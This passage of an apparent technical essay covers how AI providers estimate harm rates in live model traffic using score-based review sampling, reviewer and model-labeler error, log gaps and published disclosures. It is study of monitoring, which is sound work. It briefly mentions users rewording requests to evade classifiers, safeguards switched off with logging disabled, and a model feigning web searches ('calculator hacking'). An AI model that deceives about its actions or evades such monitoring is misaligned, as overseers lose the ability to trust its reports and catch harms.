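The provider should also hide the risk scores from reviewers. Suppose reviewers trust a low score and catch only 40% of the harmful outputs in the low band instead of 80%. The estimate falls by 0.038 percentage points, and reviewers miss the same harms as the classifier. The uniform share cannot correct this, because reviewers see those outputs and still mislabel them. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians gave their own ratings before they saw the automated result.

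Seeding the queue with known harmful outputs and giving reviewers feedback is less clearly useful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to make people miss fewer rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also caused more false alarms. That is a poor trade when harms are rare, because at a harm rate of 0.2175%, raising the false-positive rate by 0.04 percentage points changes the estimate as much as raising recall from 70% to 88%.

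### Language models as labelers

A language model can label far more outputs than people can. It does not get tired, and if it handles each output separately, the rest of the queue cannot affect its labels. Dobi and colleagues compared models with human reviewers at Pinterest on items that policy experts had already labeled. The table shows differences, in percentage points, from a single review by a trained reviewer who was not a policy expert. Each area is a separate content policy.

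| Labeler | Recall, area A | False-positive rate, area A | Recall, area B | False-positive rate, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Majority of three model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |

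Three people did better than one person on both measures, but no single model did. In area A, where Pinterest had tuned its prompts to minimize false positives, the model majority had fewer false positives than one person but missed more violations. That can be a good tradeoff when the harm is rare.

A fall of 2.7 points is possible only if the single reviewer's false-positive rate was at least 2.7% on these items. At that rate, live traffic that is 0.2% harmful would appear nearly 3% harmful. Expert-labeled test sets can contain many difficult items, so reviewers' error rates on them do not apply to a log in which most outputs are obviously harmless.

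Models' errors can also follow a pattern in the data. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance compared model labels with crowd ratings on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of those without "you" or a related form and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

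Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so this bias created a false trend. With each level of reply depth, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Making substitutions such as "they" for "you" throughout a 5% sample removed two thirds of the distortion.

Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points per level, because the correction divides the measured slope by r − f, which is less than one. Yue and Vance simulated the correction with 2,000 validation labels for 471 combinations of labeler, dataset and trend. In 56% of the cases where it could be calculated, the corrected trend was further from the human trend than the uncorrected one was. A single pair of error rates can correct an overall rate, but comparing weeks, bands or kinds of conversation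 requires separate error rates for each.

Haiku did not over-flag "you" in a set of dialogues between people and chatbots, so the same bias may not affect a provider's logs. But it still underestimated the trend in those dialogues when it was asked about safety and shown the previous turn. As a dialogue went on, the share of unsafe turns rose by 1.02 points per turn by human labels and by 0.52 by Haiku's.

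Yue and Vance conclude that the model should help choose a designed sample and people should provide its final labels. Their method, Threadsafe, spends a tenth of the budget on a pilot and the rest on four waves. Before each wave, it uses all the human labels so far to predict the remaining ones. It then samples most heavily from comments that have a large effect on the target and uncertain labels, and draws at least a tenth of the wave uniformly.

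Threadsafe combines this defensive mixture with the prediction-corrected estimate, so a bad model cannot bias the result relative to the human labels. Yue and Vance also tested a labeler that used the true labels to mislead the sampling. In simulated audits that used 1,000 to 8,000 labels from fully labeled data, 95% intervals contained the human trend 94.9% of the time. About 1,000 human labels were enough to reject Haiku's rising trend, but 8,000 were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change.

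One safeguard in Threadsafe would suit a provider with overconfident scores. It pulls each prediction toward 50% in proportion to the fitted model's uncertainty. Removing it lowered the intervals' worst coverage from 91.6% to 86.2% without making them narrower. The tests are weaker evidence about very rare harms, since at least 7.5% of the items in every dataset were positive.

Even with a good model judge, a study can still need many human reviews. Kim shows that, with uniform sampling, a study that would need n* human reviews without a model needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) with one, however many outputs the model rates. Here ρ² is the share of the variance in human ratings that the model's ratings explain. With n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the minimum is 60. In the blind-spot case, even the bands' true harm rates explain only 9% of the variance in the labels, so predictions based on those rates would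 save at most 9% of the reviews.

### A second review or another output?

A provider can use its reviews to label more outputs or to check existing labels. The table compares four ways to use 2,000 reviews in the blind-spot case, with the λ = 0.2 mixture and reviewers who make independent mistakes. The last column assumes that the provider knows the error rates and corrects for them.

| Use of the reviews | Outputs read | Measured rate | Standard error after correction (points) |
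|---|---|---|---|
| One review each | 2,000 | 0.37% | 0.31 |
| Three reviews each, majority decides | 667 | 0.20% | 0.27 |
| Second review of every output labeled harmful, both must agree | 1,900 | 0.14% | 0.19 |
| The same, but only in the low band | 1,999 | 0.17% | 0.19 |

Rechecking only the outputs labeled harmful works better than triple review because it removes nearly all the false positives with few extra reviews. It also lowers recall from 80% to 64%, since the second reviewer misses some real harms, but the provider needs to know recall less precisely than the false positive rate.

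Almost all of the benefit comes from the low band. Reviewers label only about one low-band output harmful each week, yet mistakes in that band account for 95% of the false-positive bias. Because there are so few of these outputs, a provider can send each one to a panel of experts instead of a single second reviewer. When its measured rate jumps, Pinterest similarly sends the violations that most influence the estimate to policy experts.

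The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Pinterest's experts find that most false positives are borderline items, which could mislead a second reviewer too. If two reviewers shared half of their mistakes, a second review would reduce the false-positive rate only to about 0.1%, which is as high as the true harm rate in the low band. Reviewers should at least work separately. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, having two people search together did not help them find more of the rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into the queue did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

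For common outcomes, it is often better to review more outputs than to have several people review each one. In Yue and Vance's simulations, intervals were 1.53 times as wide with one rater per comment as with the full panel's labels, and 1.16 times as wide with a majority of three. But one rater each for three times as many comments takes the same number of ratings as a majority of three, and would reduce the 1.53 to about 0.88. The two options also measure different things, because the average of single ratings is not the same as the rate at which majorities find toxicity.

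Reviewing more outputs does not help once the labels are the main source of error. Dobi and colleagues report that, for many policies, day-to-day changes in the measured rate come less from sampling error than from how the labeler interprets the policy and from shifts in the mix of topics. In the provider's case, if the reviewers' false-positive rate shifted by 0.1 points, the estimate would move by 0.1 points whether they read 2,000 outputs or 200,000.

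## Does the guarantee survive deployment?

A defensive mixture gives every logged output a minimum chance of review, but outputs missing from the log cannot be drawn. The 1/λ limit and the confidence intervals therefore apply only to logged outputs, even if reviewers never make a mistake.

### Outputs missing from the log

Published harm rates can leave out much of a model's use. The rates that Williams and colleagues report cover only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude Temporary Chats, staff traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies build on the models. Technical limits also ruled out conversations with attached files. Sharma and colleagues studied only consumer conversations on Claude.ai. Business customers and people who attach files ask for different things, so their harm rates could be higher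 or lower.

If a share m of all outputs is missing, the true rate is

H = (1 − m) × (logged rate) + m × (missing rate),

so the logged rate differs from H by

m × (logged rate − missing rate).

The error is therefore at most the missing share times the largest difference in rates that the provider considers possible, and more reviews do not reduce this limit. The original log has a harm rate of 0.1415%. If 5% of outputs are missing and their harm rate is at most ten times the logged rate, the error is at most 0.064 percentage points, about one and a half times the standard error of the defensive mixture. If 30% are missing, under the same assumption, the error could be 0.38 points, 2.7 times the logged rate. Without any assumption about the missing outputs, all of them might be harmful, and the error could be almost 5 points with only 5% missing.

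A provider can at least measure m, by comparing the number of responses its servers produced with the number in the log. It may also be able to run a model on conversations that staff aren't allowed to read, and keep only the totals. Sharma and colleagues took a similar approach, using models to label and summarize the conversations.

Outputs can also disappear between selection and review. Suppose users delete 10% of the harmful outputs and 2% of the harmless ones during that time. If the provider drops the deleted outputs and calculates the rate from the rest, its estimate is about 8% too low in relative terms. That is a small error for a single week, but introducing a delete button could make the estimated rate of harm fall even if the true rate stayed the same.

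Missing outputs are often unusual. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant for internal use that switched off the blocking of harmful biological content and the recording of flagged traffic. As a result, no reviewer would see the conversations with the weakest safeguards. The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could later run a model over every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

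Outputs without a risk score are a milder problem, because the provider can still select them for review. Pinterest gives such items a stand-in score, such as the day's median, which keeps new content in the sample. But most outputs are harmless, so a median score puts an unscored output among the safest. Suppose the low band includes 20,000 outputs that have no score because the classifier can't read their attachments, and 1% of them are harmful. Neyman allocation gives the low band 1,444 reviews, of which about 30 would go to these outputs. Giving them their own band, with 150 of those reviews, would cut the variance of the overall estimate by about 31%.

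### What blocking leaves behind

Many providers use a classifier to block harmful outputs as well as to score them. If the same classifier does both, it removes the easiest harms to find before sampling starts. The table shows how the original log would look if the provider blocked the whole high band.

| | All outputs generated | Outputs delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs | 1,000,000 | 995,000 |
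| Harmful outputs | 1,415 | 415 |
| Harm rate | 0.1415% | 0.0417% |
| Harms found in 2,000 random reviews | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Harms found under Neyman allocation | 45 | 2.2 |
| Standard error under Neyman allocation, relative to the rate | 29% | 89% |
| Random sample's variance divided by Neyman's | 4.1 | 1.5 |

Blocking removes 71% of the harm, but it also removes most of the benefit of using the scores to choose outputs for review. All the remaining harmful outputs have low or middling scores, so the scores are little help in finding them. Neyman allocation now gives the low band 1,618 reviews and the middle band 382, which is similar to a random sample. The defensive mixture does almost as well as Neyman allocation, with 67% of a random sample's variance, but its relative uncertainty is three times what it was before blocking.

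Torabi and colleagues faced this problem at Facebook, where classifiers removed the clearest violations and the company estimated the rate of violations in what remained. A second classifier with different weaknesses can help. If it picked out 5,000 of the remaining low-band outputs, and 2% of those were harmful, the advantage of Neyman allocation would rise from 1.5 times to 2.4 times.

Blocking also makes the harm rate among outputs the model generates differ from the rate among outputs users receive. Lowering the blocking threshold reduces the second rate without changing the first. The provider should keep blocked outputs in the log as a separate band, since a few hundred reviews of that band are enough to measure both rates. Those reviews would also show how much harmless material the classifier blocks, which is 4,000 outputs a week in this example.

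### Many outputs from one user

Harmful outputs tend to come in clusters, because a person who gets one often asks for more. This doesn't affect the variance formulas if the provider draws outputs one at a time from a fixed log, but it does if reviewers read whole conversations, which can be easier because they already know the context.

The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect gives the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

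design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of outputs reviewed per conversation and ρ is the correlation between labels in the same conversation. If reviewers read 200 random conversations of ten outputs each and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. Their 2,000 reviews give an estimate about as precise as 540 reviews of outputs from different conversations would, and the standard error rises from 0.084 to 0.16 percentage points.

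Clustering also makes the true rate less stable. If 1,415 people each received one harmful output, chance alone would change that total by about 3% from one week to the next. If 28 people received about 50 each, the typical change would be about 19%, because the total would depend heavily on whether a few of them logged in. These swings would appear even in a perfect count of each week's log, and even if neither the model nor its users in general had changed. Reporting how many different users received the harmful outputs would help readers interpret them.

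Williams and colleagues calculate their error bars as if each response were an independent draw. These error bars are suitable for the rate in the sampled traffic, but they may understate how much the rate would differ in another, similar week.

### Scores that go out of date

Scores can change between the draw and the review, for instance when the provider installs a new classifier. The provider must still calculate each output's weight from the probability that applied when it was drawn. Under Neyman allocation, a harmful output from the high band represents 23 outputs and adds 0.0023 percentage points to the estimate. If the new classifier moved that output to the low band and the provider recalculated its weight, the output would represent 658 outputs and add 0.066 points. An inaccurate score does not bias the estimate, but recalculating the weight this way would.

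Scores also lag behind new kinds of harm. At Facebook, each policy got roughly 1,000 new labels a day, too few to train a classifier, so the company used labels gathered over a longer period. Torabi and colleagues warn that a classifier trained this way may miss emerging trends.

Some users also deliberately adapt to the classifier, because they can learn something about what it recognizes from each blocked request. Suppose users in the original log reword their requests so that half of the high band's 1,000 harmful outputs move to the low band. The harm rate stays at 0.1415%. With the same division of reviews, the variance of the mixture rises from 25% to 67% of a random sample's, but the estimate is still right on average. Reviewers now find about 19 harmful outputs in the high band instead of 35, so a provider that tracked only flagged outputs would wrongly conclude that harm had fallen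 by almost half.

The 1/λ limit holds even if users know exactly how the classifier works, because the classifier's scores don't affect uniform selection. Users would have to predict or influence the random draw to avoid review.

### Why a change is harder to establish than a level

To tell whether harm has risen, the provider subtracts one week's uncertain estimate from another's. If the two weeks have independent samples and equal standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either estimate. For the defensive mixture in the original log, the standard error of the difference is 0.059 percentage points. A change has to be 2.8 times that, or 0.17 points, for the provider to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, so the harm rate would have to more than double. Detecting a 25% change with the same probability would take about 44,000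 reviews a week.

Averaging over longer periods helps, but it delays detection. Torabi and colleagues report that experts at Facebook considered 30 days the longest averaging period that would still show major changes. If harm doubles for the last three days, the 30-day average rises by only 10%.

Dobi and colleagues compare seven-day averages at Pinterest. If h is half the width of a single day's 95% interval and daily errors are independent, the smallest relative change they can detect with 80% probability is about

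0.76 × h/H.

They call this a best case, since errors on neighboring days are often related. If ρ_ℓ is the correlation between estimates ℓ days apart, the variance of a seven-day average grows by the factor

1 + 2 Σ (1 − ℓ/7)ρ_ℓ, summed over ℓ = 1 to 6.

With a correlation of 0.2 at every distance, this factor is 2.2, so the standard error of each average is 48% larger. Dobi and colleagues therefore also check the detectable change against past data.

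When a provider subtracts one week's rate from another's, a constant bias largely cancels, but changes in the bias do not. If a large customer opts out of data use, for example, the logged rate can change although no output has become more or less harmful. Upper confidence limits are also a poor basis for comparison because they fall when reviewers label more items, even if the violation rate stays the same. With no violations found, 1,000 random labels give a one-sided 95% limit of about 0.3%, and 30,000 give 0.01%. Torabi and colleagues report that Facebook gave regulators an upper limit for rare violations, taken from the upper end of its 95% interval.

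Williams and colleagues found that, in ChatGPT data, the rate of the typical category of misbehavior varied more between weeks with the same model than between one model and the next. The categories with the most variation differed more between models. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, could explain some of the weekly variation.

Even large samples leave some changes uncertain. The measured rate of unsafe self-harm responses fell from 5.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 3.7 for GPT-5.4. Given the sample sizes, these rates correspond to about 10 and 26 cases, respectively. The difference of 1.3 per 100,000 has a standard error of about 1.7, so the data are consistent with no change or a rise.

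### What social platforms do

Pinterest has used score-based sampling every day for more than a year. Its production results compare sampling by views and risk score with sampling by views alone:

| Policy area | Labels per day | Increase in the violating share of the sample | Smallest detectable weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times | 6.5% |
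| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times | 5.0% |

Finding more violations does not by itself make an estimate more precise, and Dobi and colleagues do not report how much the intervals narrowed in production. The detectable changes are more informative. By the formula above, detecting a 5% change requires a daily sample as informative as a random sample with about 900 violations. Policy area C achieves this with 10,000 labels, so either its violations are much more common than the harms in the provider's log, or its scores are much better. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential. Labeling by language models costs Pinterest less than a tenth as much as human review.

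When Pinterest updates the model that produces its risk scores, it computes the estimate with the old scores, with the new ones, and sometimes with none. These estimates should agree within their uncertainty, and in practice the updates have slightly changed the width of the intervals but not the level of the estimates. Comparing the estimates is a good test for mistakes in the weights, but not for the quality of the scores.

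Pinterest also saves each day's weights, labels, and policy and prompt versions. It can then relabel old samples after a policy change, so that the new definition is not mistaken for a trend. However, its sampling formula includes only a negligible floor, so the weights have no useful upper limit.

Other platforms publish their rates. Meta released ml_sampler, an open-source tool that uses model scores to choose a probability sample, and archived it in 2021. Meta reports prevalence as a share of views. For hate speech on Facebook, prevalence was 0.10% to 0.11% in the third quarter of 2020. YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the share of views going to videos that break its rules, based on reviewers' labels for a sample of videos. When YouTube introduced the measure in 2021, it reported a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% for the previous quarter. These rates are close to the provider's 0.1415%,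 but they are shares of views rather than outputs.

### What AI companies have disclosed

As of December 2026, no AI company appears to have published a harm rate for its live traffic that it estimated using a defensive mixture. The main disclosures from 2025 and 2026 rely on random samples or do not explain how the company chose which outputs to review.

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of distress among ChatGPT users and reported that an update had reduced undesired responses in live traffic by 65% for mental health and for self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. The announcement omits the rates before and after the update, the method used to select messages, and any uncertainty intervals. In a separate test, clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable, because its definitions and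 tools keep changing.

Sharma and colleagues explain their method in much more detail. They randomly sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. They estimate that 0.048% of conversations show signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted view of reality, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%.

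That interval covers only sampling error. In a validation test, the small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that should have gone on to the next stage. If it also removed a tenth of the cases in this category, the true rate would be about 0.053%, which is above the interval. The conversations it removed had no chance of a full rating, which is the same problem as the unreviewed low band on a smaller scale. Rating a uniform sample of them would give an estimate of how many cases the small model removed.

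Errors by the larger model could matter more. More than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as severe. In its summary of the research, Anthropic reports moderate potential for reality distortion in about one conversation in 245 and severe potential in one in 1,300. If the model rated 5% of the moderate cases as severe, the severe rate would be about 0.02 percentage points too high, roughly a quarter of the reported figure.

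Anthropic keeps Claude.ai conversations for a limited period, so the researchers could not draw comparable samples from earlier months. To study the trend, they used conversations with user feedback. Moderate or severe cases became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic notes that the cause could be a change in who gives feedback or what they choose to rate.

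Williams and colleagues used uniform samples of about 200,000 conversations for each of three models and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. With the larger sample, the standard error for a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is about 20% of the rate. Sampling by risk score is less necessary when a model can label this many outputs, but the labeling model's errors then matter more. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million. They suggest stratified sampling with a correction as future work.

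OpenAI has since included such rates in its release documents. Its system card for GPT-5.5 estimates rates of disallowed content on prompts that resemble live traffic. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts these rates for GPT-5.6 Sol by having the new model answer a uniform sample of past conversations, and predicts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses. These figures describe the model's output before other safeguards act on it.

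| Disclosure | Selection | Labels | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Not explained | Not explained for live traffic | No intervals |
| Sharma and colleagues | Random, then screening by a model | A model, checked against human labels | 95% intervals |
| Williams and colleagues | Uniform | A model, using previously validated instructions | Standard errors |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 forecasts | Uniform, from past conversations | Automatic | Significance tests for changes |

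Rates from different documents are hard to compare. Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, seven times the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since changed its simulation pipeline, and says that its policies and graders also change over time, so the gap doesn't measure how much the model improved. The changes were large enough that OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release.

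The GPT-5.6 card therefore compares two simulations made with the same pipeline. It reports two statistically significant changes: sexual content rises from 0.05% to 0.07%, and poor responses on mental health fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test has a 10% chance of a false alarm for each category, and OpenAI did not adjust it for the number of categories. With ten categories and no real changes, the test would produce one false alarm on average.

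Some other published figures are not harm rates. Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, but bans can rise because of more abuse, better detection or more fake accounts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This compares the two models on the same work, but it does not measure how often either misbehaves for customers.

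### Reusing an old calibration

A provider might prefer to review outputs thoroughly once and then estimate the rate of harmful outputs in the following weeks from the scores alone. Wu and Resnick (2024) explain how in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. Reviewers label a sample, which the provider may choose by score, and their labels show how often outputs with each score are harmful. To estimate the rate in a later week, the provider must then assume that one part of the relationship between score and harm has stayed the same.

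The provider can assume a stable calibration curve, which means that outputs with a given score are harmful as often as before. It then multiplies each score band's new size by its old harm rate and adds up the results. Alternatively, the provider can assume that harmful and harmless outputs each keep their own earlier mix of scores, and look for the harm rate that would produce the new distribution of scores.

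These assumptions can lead to very different answers. If the high band grows from 0.5% to 1% of outputs and the low band shrinks to match, the estimated harm rate rises from 0.14% to 0.24% with a stable calibration curve, but to 0.85% with stable score distributions. The second estimate is larger because harmless outputs still score high so rarely that only a large increase in harm could explain the growth. If the high band instead shrinks to 0.4%, the estimate is 0.12% with a stable calibration curve and zero with stable score distributions.

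Wu and Resnick tested both methods on simulated data where they knew which assumption was true. The table shows average estimates over 1,000 repetitions, with the correct method for each case in bold.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | Earlier rate | New rate | Estimate from calibration curve | Estimate from score distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 20% | 60% | 53% | **60%** |
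| Score distributions | Weak | 20% | 60% | 24% | **61%** |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23% | 60% | **58%** | 63% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31% | 33% | **33%** | 98% |

With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption puts the estimate off by a few percentage points. With a weak one, an estimate based on the calibration curve barely rises when the true rate triples, and one based on the score distributions rises by 67 percentage points when the true rate rises by two. The confidence intervals don't account for this error. For the estimate of 24%, the 95% interval ran from 23% to 26%, although the true rate was 60%.

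The more reasonable assumption depends on what changed. If more users ask about a risky subject but the model handles each kind of request as before, the calibration curve may be stable. If the model produces the same kinds of harmful answers more often, the score distributions may be stable instead. In a live system, both the curve and the distributions can change at once.

Williams and colleagues' simulations reuse past conversations instead of a past calibration. In a test on 20 categories of misbehavior, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but they had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases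 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live system, such as in how tools behaved, and not from changes in what users asked.

A provider worried about new harms can't safely rely on either of Wu and Resnick's assumptions. In the blind-spot case, the low band's harm rate rises fivefold but the sizes of the three bands stay the same. Both methods' estimates therefore stay at 0.1415%, while the true rate is 0.2175%. The estimates would also appear extremely precise, because they use the scores of all million outputs. The methods can provide a daily figure between reviews, but only new labels from the low band can show that the old calibration no longer holds.
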